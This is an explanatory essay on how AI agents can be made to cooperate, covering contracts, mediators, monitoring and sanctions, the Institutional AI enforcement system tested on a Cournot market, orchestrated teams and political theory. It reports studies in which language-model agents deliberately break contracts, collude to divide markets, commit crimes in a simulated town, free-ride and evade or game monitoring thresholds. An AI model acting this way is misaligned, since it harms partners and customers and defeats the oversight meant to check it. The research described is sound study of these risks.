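Ng and Shen then attacked the market that had a mediator. They replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents and refined the attackers' instructions over six versions. The strongest attack spread distrust among honest traders and wasted their resources, which cut the honest traders' earnings by 13%. This comparison is weak because they ran each version only once and used an older model, DeepSeek-V3. One of the early attacks appeared to raise honest traders' earnings by 14%, so a change of this size could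 be due to chance. The attackers also could not corrupt the mediator, which was part of the simulation's software.

### When the enforcer is unreliable

The calculations for contracts and mediators assume that somebody trustworthy enforces the contract or runs the mediator. Suppose instead that a court makes a lone defector pay only with probability e. The expected payment is then 1.5e, which must exceed 1 to deter defection, so e must be more than 2/3. Doubling the payment to 3 lowers the threshold to 1/3 but also doubles what a dishonest player could win with a false accusation.

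A dishonest mediator is dangerous because agents that delegate give up control of their actions. Suppose A and B both delegate, but the mediator secretly favours B. The mediator cooperates for A and defects for B, so A gets 0 instead of the 1 it could have got by defecting. If A expects B to delegate and thinks the mediator is honest with probability p, A can expect 2p from delegating. That is better than defecting only if p is more than 1/2.

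Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on contracts that nobody enforced. Acting as a customer and a catering supplier, the models negotiated deliveries and payments, then carried out the contract over 11 weeks. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations.

The models' contracts did not always benefit both sides. Prices could change, and food could spoil or get lost on the way, but the models rarely included terms for these events unless the researchers told them to. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average.

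To test whether the models would honour contracts, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made ones and a partner that complied as long as they did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier could no longer retaliate, as in the last round of a repeated game.

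A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. Breaches were about as common when the contracts were easier to fulfil. Telling the models not to breach first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13%, though the models also earned less. The prospect of future dealings can therefore partly substitute for enforcement by a court, at least when an agent believes those dealings will happen.

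### Courts, escrow and code

To enforce a contract, a court has to find out what happened, rule honestly and make the loser pay. Jackson and Wilkie's model assumes a court can do all of this, since promises in the model are legally enforceable and a court can observe every action. Collecting payment may be especially hard when the loser is a software agent with no assets, because the court has to identify the agent's owner and reach the owner's money.

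Escrow makes collection easier. A and B could each deposit 1.5 points with a third party before they play. If only one of them defects, the third party gives that player's deposit to the other. Otherwise, it returns both deposits. The players have to trust the third party to judge correctly who defected and not to keep the deposits.

A self-executing contract, often called a smart contract, is a program that holds the deposits and pays them out automatically. The players no longer need an honest person to hold the money, but they must trust that the program expresses what they agreed, that nobody can tamper with it, and that it receives accurate information. The program can check whether a payment has arrived on its own ledger, but it needs outside information to determine whether the caterer did a good job.

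*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts written in code with contracts written in ordinary language. Two agents had to cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each had plenty of chips in one colour and none in the other, so they often needed to use their chips for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke an average of 32% of their promises to do so.

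In one version of the experiment, software carried out the agents' contract automatically. In another, an AI judge read their negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the software and 46% with the judge.

The judge was highly accurate, so mistaken rulings do not explain the poor result. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both agents to finish. Agents with a contract in ordinary language relied on it too much and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. The models were mostly small or old, so newer ones may not make this mistake.

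On boards where only one agent needed help, an automatic contract raised that agent's average reward by 68%, while the stronger agent's reward did not change significantly. Contracts that let agents trade points instead of moves often produced lopsided deals on these boards, so the form of a contract can affect who benefits from it.

No contract can provide for everything. For example, a contract that requires 100 meals a week whatever happens may force a supplier with a flooded kitchen to spend more on the meals than they are worth to the customer. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, proved that when contracts cannot distinguish all the circumstances that matter, no common mechanism can eliminate all loss of welfare. Agents that give weight to one another's welfare can remove the remaining loss, so agents' values matter even when enforcement is perfect.

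### AI arbitrators and delegates

An arbitrator can interpret an incomplete contract, but human arbitration costs too much for many small deals. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes AI arbitrators that would work as follows:

1. The parties agree in advance to use the arbitrator, and both confirm that it has understood their contract.
2. If a dispute arises, the arbitrator collects records and messages and interviews both sides.
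3. It explains its ruling and carries it out, for example by releasing money from escrow.
4. Either party can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review, or a larger one to involve human auditors. A court remains the last resort.

The parties would have to trust the arbitrator to weigh evidence well, treat both sides fairly and resist manipulation. Forethought thinks that current systems may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases and cannot handle conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. No one can yet verify an arbitrator's neutrality to the standard required. Forethought suggests starting with low-stakes disputes that take place entirely online, where the evidence is easier to check. An arbitrator that runs on the same model as one of the parties may also repeat that party's mistakes.

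Forethought also describes negotiation by AI delegates. Each person would tell a delegate what they want, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral system that receives private information from both sides and proposes a deal. Unlike a mediator in Monderer and Tennenholtz's sense, this system would not act for anyone, and the people could reject its proposal. It could help address one of the causes of war that Fearon identifies, because a strong state could prove its strength to the system without revealing military secrets to its rival.

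According to Forethought, impossibility theorems imply that a party will sometimes gain by misleading such a system, unless the system gives up many good deals. People would also have to trust their delegates to pursue their real interests and not just tell them what they want to hear, and developers do not yet know how to ensure this. The security that high-stakes negotiations would need does not exist yet either.

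Forethought warns that tools for confidential coordination could also help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. A court can refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement, but a self-executing contract will pay out regardless of who gets hurt, unless somebody has the power to stop it.

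## Rules backed by monitoring and sanctions

A contract binds only the agents that accept it, and sellers who fix prices have no reason to sign one that protects their customers. A rule can apply to every agent in a market, including those that don't agree to it, if somebody watches for breaches and penalises them.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose A gains 1 point by defecting. Monitors detect the defection with probability p, and A then loses S points. The average penalty for defecting is p × S, so a self-interested agent complies if:

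p × S > 1

If monitors catch 20% of defections, the penalty must exceed 5 points to deter defection. If they catch half, a penalty above 2 points is enough. Contracts that rely on an unreliable court must meet the same condition.

In theory a heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, but an agent cannot lose more than it or its owner has. Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose they penalise defectors 20% of the time and innocent agents 5% of the time, with a penalty of S points. Defecting then raises an agent's average penalty from 0.05 × S to 0.2 × S, so S must exceed about 6.7 to deter an agent that would gain one point by defecting. At that level, honest agents lose an average of a third of a point per round to mistaken penalties.

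In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents and found that detection can fail at several stages. The agents ran on a Grok model because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. They could punch, intimidate or rob one another, or burn down buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty.

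Reports led to a proven crime 92% of the time when the software kept a signed record of every action, and 42% of the time when proof depended on witnesses. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, however good the proof. Intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Because so few crimes were reported, the average penalty per crime was about 69 points, less than the gain. The penalty for a proven report would have had to exceed about 240 points to outweigh it.

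A larger penalty might not have stopped the worst offender, an agent named Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. It typically offended again within an hour of game time. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated reports against it as more conflict. The deterrence condition assumes that an agent cares about what the penalty takes away, and Anchor apparently did not.

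Software that blocked the four criminal actions before they took effect kept crime at zero in all eight runs. The researchers were testing their own software, though they published their predictions in advance and reported every run. Such software also blocks only the actions its designers thought to list. When it allowed a limited number of crimes, agents in one run used up their quota of intimidation and switched to punching.

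### Who pays to punish

Enforcement can benefit a group but leave the member who enforces worse off. Suppose one member of a group of five free-rides, and another can spend 1 point to punish it. The punishment makes the free-rider contribute in the next round, and that contribution is worth 0.4 points to each of the other four. Together the four gain 1.6 points, but the punisher gets back only 0.4 of the point it spent, so each of them would rather leave the punishing to someone else. This is second-order free-riding. An agent can contribute its full share to the common pot and still free-ride on other agents' efforts to punish those who don't.

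If the punished agent went on contributing for three rounds, the punisher would get back 1.2 points, a net gain. It would still do better if another member did the punishing. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but somebody would have to give up points for that too.

Retaliation raises the price further. In the simulated town, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

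Peer punishment performed worst of the eight arrangements Ng and Shen tested in a market with hostile traders. Any agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Honest agents earned 685 points, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others, but that can't be the whole explanation, because earnings should have stayed near 1,209 if nobody had punished anyone. Honest agents were already earning much less in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile traders arrived, so they may have been wasting points on punishing one another. Agents earned more, 1,352 points, when they could see one another's reputations and cut ties with cheats at little loss to themselves. Each figure comes from a single run.

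### Agents that choose or fund sanctions

People often pay to punish free riders, as students did in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models would too. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. In both groups, contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members. In one group, members received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

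The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 contributed the most, slightly more than the 18.3 tokens people contributed in a similar experiment, and it almost always joined the group with sanctions. The five reasoning models and settings, all from OpenAI, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens on average. One of them, o1-mini, gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions and usually avoided the group with sanctions. Not every reasoning model free-rode, since o3-mini at its medium setting always joined the group with sanctions and never gave five tokens or fewer, but it seldom gave much more than half of its tokens.

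The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards seemed to be enough among copies already willing to contribute, but it is less clear that they would restrain an agent determined to free-ride.

Reasoning models differ from other models in more than their reasoning, so this comparison does not show that reasoning caused the free-riding. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by varying whether a single model reasoned before deciding. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of single-round public goods games when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning.

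Li and Shirado also gave models the chance to pay to punish someone who had treated a third party unfairly. GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart. For DeepSeek and Claude, the reasoning versions punished less when they were the victims but more when they were bystanders. The evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation is more consistent than the evidence that it reduces punishment. All these models date from early 2025 or before. In the later CoopEval experiments, newer models defected almost every time with or without reasoning, so free-riding is no longer limited to reasoning models.

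Giving agents the power to punish can reduce cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) had six sizes of Qwen 2.5 play ten-round public goods games with and without punishment. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas it had raised them by about 12 tokens in people. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. Some people punish generous contributors in revenge for earlier fines, but these models often did so in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge. The largest model punished low contributors instead.

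These models are small and old, and the results of such games can depend on trivial details. Bin Tareaf (2026) found in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* that swapping the order of two actions listed in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

Agents seem no more inclined to punish one another when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), groups of six agents could propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. They preferred minimum contributions and general calls for fairness. The penalties they did propose, such as 5% for contributing too little, did not require any member to pay to impose them.

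The researchers also used an automated search to find rules for the same games. In the public goods game, the search produced rules that told agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who did not. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure of productivity, survival and harm, while groups that wrote their own scored 0.38. The researchers then changed the game so that each contribution lost a quarter of its value. Agents under the imposed rules kept contributing and scored 0.48, while groups that wrote their own rules adapted and scored 0.54. An effective sanction can therefore do damage if it enforces a rule that no longer makes sense.

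Agents may also reject penalties even when they know what is needed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes five agents that share a fishery and can turn proposed laws into short programs that run automatically. The laws can fine members for excessive catches or expel them. The paper reports that the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down.

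### The Institutional AI proposal

An outside body can enforce rules when agents are unwilling to take on the burden of enforcing them. Pierucci and colleagues propose such a body in *Institutional AI*. They argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour, because a model may learn goals its developer did not intend or ignore its instructions under pressure. They would therefore design the agents' surroundings so that complying is each agent's best option, whatever its goals.

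The system works as follows:

1. Its designers publish a machine-readable rulebook before the agents make any decisions. At its centre is a "governance graph", which lists the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Arrows between the states show every permitted change, and the rulebook gives the penalties and time limits.
2. An observer program, the Oracle, runs fixed statistical tests on public market data. If the results cross a threshold, it opens a case and attaches the evidence.
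3. Published decision rules use the case and the agent's current state to select an arrow.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph contains this arrow and that the agent is in the right state to follow it. It then applies the declared penalty and cannot apply any other.
5. The Controller records the case, the evidence and the change of state in a permanent log. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the rulebook, so anyone can check which version was in force.
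6. The agent can return to good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and an agent that complies for long enough earns credits that reduce its fines.

Each rule specifies who it applies to, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. For example, firms must choose their output independently, and if the Oracle detects signs of collusion, a firm moves from "active" to "warned". The format builds on work by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources.

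The Oracle does not use a language model. Neither program changes an agent's decisions, so a firm can keep colluding and pay the fines.

### The Cournot market test

Pierucci and colleagues tested the proposal in a companion paper, with Bracale Syrnikov as first author. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Lin and colleagues had reported in 2024 that language-model agents divided such a market between themselves without communicating.

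The market has two firms and two products. In the version with unequal costs, each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. With the demand Lin and colleagues used, competing firms both sell both products at about $63. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each firm's profit rises by about a quarter.

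The researchers scored this division of the market using two measures. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if they share it equally and 1 if one firm supplies all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products, from 0 for an even split to 1 if it makes only one of them. They compared both with their values in the competitive equilibrium, where firms already specialise a little because their costs differ. Each run received a score from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run scored 4 if concentration was more than 80% above the competitive level or specialisation was more than 150% above it.

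The experiment compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and dividing the market, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, the Oracle and Controller enforced the rulebook. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, and a suspended firm could not produce for several rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as two copies of one model or as a mixed pair.

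| Regime | Average score | Runs scoring 3 or 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforcement | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the score of Grok-4 Fast pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60.

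The deterrence condition helps explain why fines had to escalate. The extra profit from dividing the market makes up almost 20% of a colluding firm's earnings in a round. A 35% fine therefore deters collusion only if the firm expects to pay it in more than about 56% of rounds, while a 100% fine deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it in more than about 20% of rounds. The threat of fines alone was seldom enough. The Controller issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty or other intervention.

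The score does not measure how much customers gained. The Oracle monitored concentration and specialisation, which determined the score, and firms received notices advising them to "diversify across commodities". A firm could follow that advice and still produce too little and keep prices high. The firms' combined profits fell by 16%, but this may partly reflect the fines. The notices also included each firm's status and how to improve it, which the written ban did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of better information.

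A market of two firms is also unusually easy to monitor. During each run, no new firm could enter, the firms could not talk to each other, and the rules and thresholds stayed fixed. The researchers warn that agents might learn to stay just below a threshold. They suggest testing larger markets in which firms can communicate and look for loopholes.

Ng and Shen adapted the system for their market of 18 traders, where it monitored cheating and low production. Honest agents earned 1,288 points, 7% more than when they could only talk but 17% less than with a mediator. Earnings were more equal than under any other arrangement. This single run is modest evidence that a regulator can help in a larger market with hostile members.

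The institution is separate from the agents, so it can govern models from competing developers. It is still centralised, because one Oracle and one Controller act for the whole market. A public rulebook and log make abuse easier to notice but give no one the power to stop it.

### Identity, logs and liability

A penalty deters defection only if it affects whoever decides how the agent behaves. Suppose a suspended agent loses 6 points and monitors catch 20% of defections. The average penalty per defection is 1.2 points, enough to deter an agent that would gain 1 point by defecting. But if the owner can abandon the suspended agent and start a copy under a new name, losing only 2 points, the average penalty falls to 0.4 points, which is less than the gain.

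Copies also weaken escalating penalties. If each agent's first breach brings only a warning, an owner with a hundred copies can break the rule a hundred times before paying a fine. A regulator therefore needs to know which agents belong to the same owner and to add up their offences.

In 2025, Chan and colleagues argued that the people an agent deals with cannot rely on its training to protect them. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Chan's group calls instead for shared infrastructure outside any single agent. This infrastructure would establish agents' identities, attribute actions to them, and provide ways to report incidents and reverse harmful actions.

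Logs provide evidence of which agent took an action. In the simulated town, each action carried the digital signature of the agent that took it. Recording actions alone did not make the town stable, because the software neither blocked crimes nor penalised them.

Who keeps the log also matters. In another experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations, one of which refused criminal actions, kept the only log and judged complaints. When this organisation was honest, the agents committed no crimes. After the researchers programmed it to favour its own agents, it let them commit 71 crimes, deleted the evidence, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 false accusations it made against the other organisations' agents.

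When every organisation checked actions and kept its own copy of the record, the same tricks led to no crimes or false convictions. This followed from the design, because an action needed the approval of every organisation except the one whose agent had proposed it. The same rule would let a dishonest organisation block harmless actions, a risk the experiment did not test. Sharing complete records may also be difficult outside a simulation, because they can reveal private information and trade secrets.

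Identity and logs show who acted, but someone must still be liable for the penalty. Making the owner liable removes the advantage of replacing a sanctioned agent with a new one, provided the owner can pay. A fine of 500 deters a company with assets of 100 little more than a fine of 100 would. Regulators could require a deposit or insurance before an agent starts trading, though this would exclude some honest owners who cannot afford it.

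Liability is harder to assign when several agents cause harm together. In the Cournot market, a product's concentration rises if either firm stops making it. A fined firm cannot earn relief until concentration falls to 0.65 or below, so whether it regains good standing depends partly on what its rival produces.

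## A single coordinator

The Controller in the Cournot market could fine firms, but it left them to decide how much to produce. A single coordinator makes decisions for the other agents. In a team, the coordinator is an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In a society, it is a government or another authority with power over everyone. A team usually serves one user, who can replace a bad orchestrator, but the members of a society have conflicting interests, and there may be nobody above the authority who can replace it.

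### How an orchestrator runs a team

In an example from Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a team has to analyse a company merger. An orchestrator would typically do the following:

1. It splits the task into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One part covers news and regulation, another the companies' official filings, and another the effect on their operations.
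2. It assigns each part to a worker, taking into account what each worker can do and how well it has done before.
3. It reviews each worker's report. If a report isn't good enough, it orders the work again or changes the plan.
4. It combines the reports into one answer and decides when to stop.

An agent working alone would have to search the news, the filings and everything else in turn, and might run out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

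*InconLens* (2026) describes a central orchestrator as one of the most widely used ways to organise agents and notes that it keeps a view of the whole task. Central coordination also needs few channels. Ten workers need ten channels to an orchestrator, but 45 to all talk to each other directly. However, the orchestrator mostly sees what the workers choose to report, so details can get lost.

A model that is good at most tasks may still be poor at coordinating other agents. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) presents an orchestrator trained specifically to delegate. Across eight benchmarks, it did much better than the best worker on its own or all the workers running independently. A strong general-purpose model in the same role did considerably worse than the trained orchestrator. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) reports that most models could not keep delegation coherent over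 many steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80% for the structure of its plans but completed only 30% of the tasks.

### Five designs on an equal budget

Kim and colleagues compared five ways to organise agents:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without comparing them
- central coordination, in which workers communicate only with an orchestrator
- peer exchange, in which all the agents debate with one another until they agree
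- a hybrid, which adds some direct messages between workers to central coordination

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every design had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each member of a team could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. The table gives each design's success rate as a percentage change from the single agent's.

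| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Central coordination | Peer exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Central coordination did best on financial analysis, where it raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Even independent agents gained 57% there, so most of the improvement came from having several agents work on the task, and the rest from putting one of them in charge. Peer exchange helped more with web research, where agents benefit from exploring many leads at once. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, central coordination lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%.

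The planning tasks, set in Minecraft, show how dividing work can do harm. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used much of its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

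Over all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, centrally coordinated teams 46.3% and peer teams 47.7%. An orchestrator is therefore worth having only for some tasks, at least on a fixed budget. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) cites a similar result by Tran and Kiela, who found that a single agent matched or beat several kinds of team when both had the same number of thinking tokens. A user who can spend more has to decide whether the team's extra accuracy justifies its extra cost.

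Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. Centrally coordinated teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse, whichever developer's models they used. This fits the evidence that general ability does not make a model a good orchestrator, but it may also mean that web research depends mostly on the workers.

### What the error figures mean

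Kim and colleagues measured in two ways how much teams amplify errors. The task-level measure compares failure rates:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time on average, 1.18 times as often as single agents (53.4%). Kim and colleagues put the failure rate of teams at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents, but their average success rates imply a ratio of only about 1.0 for centrally coordinated teams.

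The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on what the agents wrote as they worked. A single agent scores 1, central coordination 4.4, the hybrid 5.1, peer exchange 7.8 and independent agents 17.2. Independent agents failed only 18% more often than single agents, so their score does not mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

The trace-level figures suggest that an orchestrator catches mistakes before they spread. Agents also overlooked information they already had at a rate of 8% under central coordination and 11% under peer exchange, compared with a baseline of 16% to 25%. But this checking adds work, and centrally coordinated teams needed an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification of errors measured in the traces did not by itself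 predict success.

### How well the results predict success

Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict success from features such as a language model's general ability, the number of tools and how the agents coordinate. On configurations not used to fit it, the model accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only ability, tools and the number of agents did almost as well (R² = 0.360), so the measures of coordination added little.

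The full model was better at ranking designs than at predicting how well they would perform. It picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for predictions from ability alone. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% figure is weaker evidence of how well the model would pick designs for new kinds of task.

Kim and colleagues are most confident in their finding that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Peer exchange on office tasks is an exception in their own data, and the term that tests the effect directly was only suggestive after they corrected for multiple tests. If the pattern holds, better models will need less help from a team on today's tasks, but people may give them larger tasks where a team could help again. The strongest models in the study, such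 as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are already well behind the best available.

### Errors that start with the orchestrator

An orchestrator can stop a worker's mistake, but it can also make its own. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which of them makes the mistake. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and tracked how many agents came to rely on it.

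In two systems with a central supervisor, LangGraph and CrewAI, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Suppose a team has one supervisor and five workers, and each is equally likely to introduce an error. With LangGraph's figures, an error would reach about 25% of the team on average, since (100 + 5 × 9.7)/6 ≈ 25. Errors from the supervisor would account for two-thirds of that spread, so its claims most need checking.

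Removing the supervisor does not stop the error from spreading. In systems where every agent broadcast to the rest, the error reached nearly every agent within three steps. In five of the six systems that Xie and colleagues tested, every agent ended up relying on the error, including in systems where some agents were assigned to review others' work.

The researchers model the spread of an error like an infection. In each round, every colleague that holds the error has a probability β of passing it on. An agent that hears from k such colleagues adopts the error with probability:

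1 − (1 − β)^k

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.67 under central coordination, where every worker listens to the supervisor. A worker that hears only from a mistaken supervisor therefore has a 67% chance of adopting the error in the first round and an 89% chance of adopting it by the second. Among peers, β was only 0.37, but peers repeat errors to each other, and an agent with three mistaken colleagues has a 75% chance of adopting the error in a single round.

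This qualifies the finding that central coordination limits the spread of errors. It does so when the errors start with workers and the orchestrator checks what the workers report.

### Designs between the two extremes

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* tested 15 settings from fully central to fully decentralised, each with the same model and five agents. In the fully central setting, a controller received the whole question and directed the other agents. In the fully decentralised one, the question went to an agent that could answer it, split it or forward it to another agent. In the settings between, a coordinator split the question and sent each piece to the central or the decentralised system with a set probability.

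An intermediate setting did best in five of the six tests. On competition mathematics, accuracy was 66.7% when about a fifth of the pieces went to the decentralised system, compared with 61.9% under full central control and 48.1% under full decentralisation. Full decentralisation did best on a set of reasoning puzzles, with 95.3%.

The intermediate settings may have done well because only they split the question in advance, rather than because they mixed the two systems. On the reasoning puzzles, the central system got 21.7% right when it received whole questions, and 75.0% when the coordinator split them first and sent practically every piece to it. In one of the five tests that favoured an intermediate setting, the best setting sent every piece to the decentralised system. Every intermediate setting also relied on a coordinator to split the question and assemble the answer, so none was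 fully decentralised.

Workers in all these teams follow the coordinator because somebody designed the system that way. Agents in a society have different owners and no such reason to obey. Even in a team, the chief executive agent in Anthropic's game-building experiment made little difference when it had no power to enforce its decisions. An authority over a whole society needs that power, and the classic argument for it dates from the seventeenth century.

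### Hobbes's sovereign

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, in the last months of the English Civil War. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are nearly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Nobody is therefore safe by relying on their own strength.
2. Without a common power over them, people may take whatever they think they need. They often need the same things, so they become rivals.
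3. Each has a reason to attack first, because waiting gives a rival time to do so.
4. Promising to keep the peace does not help, because nobody can trust a promise that no one enforces.
5. The only way to be secure is for everyone to confer their power on one man or one assembly, as *Leviathan* concludes.

The premise of equality may not hold for AI agents. An agent with far more computing power than the rest might have nothing to fear from them, and so no reason to submit to anyone. An authority could still arise in that case, but by conquest rather than agreement.

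The claim that promises need an enforcer is partly right. When nobody enforced their catering contracts, language models broke them first in up to 90% of games. But agents that expect to meet again can have good reasons to keep their word, and the Turkana punish deserters without relying on a state.

The last step is the hardest to defend. Even if promises need an enforcer, it does not follow that one body must hold every power. Hobbes thought it did, because he expected rival authorities to end up fighting each other. He also held that the sovereign makes no promise to its subjects in return, so no agreement protects them from it.

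### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) extends the idea of a single authority to the whole world. It defines a singleton as a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is wider than central coordination. A singleton could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also consist of many agents that hold the same basic values, or that all follow a moral code which rewards them for favouring others who follow it. It could even contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

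Bostrom's case for having a singleton has the following steps:

1. Some global dangers require every major power to hold back. Examples are arms races, a race to use up the resources of space, and competition that selects for harmful traits.
2. Independent powers may be unable to solve these problems. Each can gain by going ahead while the others hold back.
3. Any singleton has the ability to solve them, because no rival can defy it.
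4. A good singleton would therefore remove dangers that might persist in a divided world.

A single coordinator could influence which AI agents spread. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, selfish assistants spread because users copied whoever earned more. The coordinator could tax selfish behaviour until cooperative assistants earned more, and those would then spread instead.

The step about independent powers is the most open to doubt. States agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and largely did so without a world government. But that problem was easier than an arms race, because substitutes were available and no state's survival depended on the chemicals.

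Bostrom also thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the long trend from bands of foragers to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. That trend does not clearly lead to a single authority, since the United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today. Better surveillance and lie detection would help a singleton to form, while cryptography could make strong central control harder.

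### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

Even an honest and capable authority would lack much of the knowledge it needs, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). It could get the best scientific knowledge by appointing experts, but much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. The people on the spot know these things. The authority would usually get them only as statistics, which lump together items that differ in ways that matter and may arrive too late to use.

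Leaving decisions to people on the spot creates a different problem, because they don't know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's answer was that prices give them the information they need. If tin becomes scarcer, because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it, its price rises and users economise or switch to something else. They can do this without knowing why tin became scarcer.

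An AI coordinator could read far more reports than any human board and respond within seconds. For Hayek, the choice between central and decentralised coordination depended on whether it is easier to bring everyone's knowledge to the centre or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together. In a small task with fixed facts, a central coordinator can do better. In Anthropic's test, groups of four agents that each held different facts did worse than a single agent that had all the facts.

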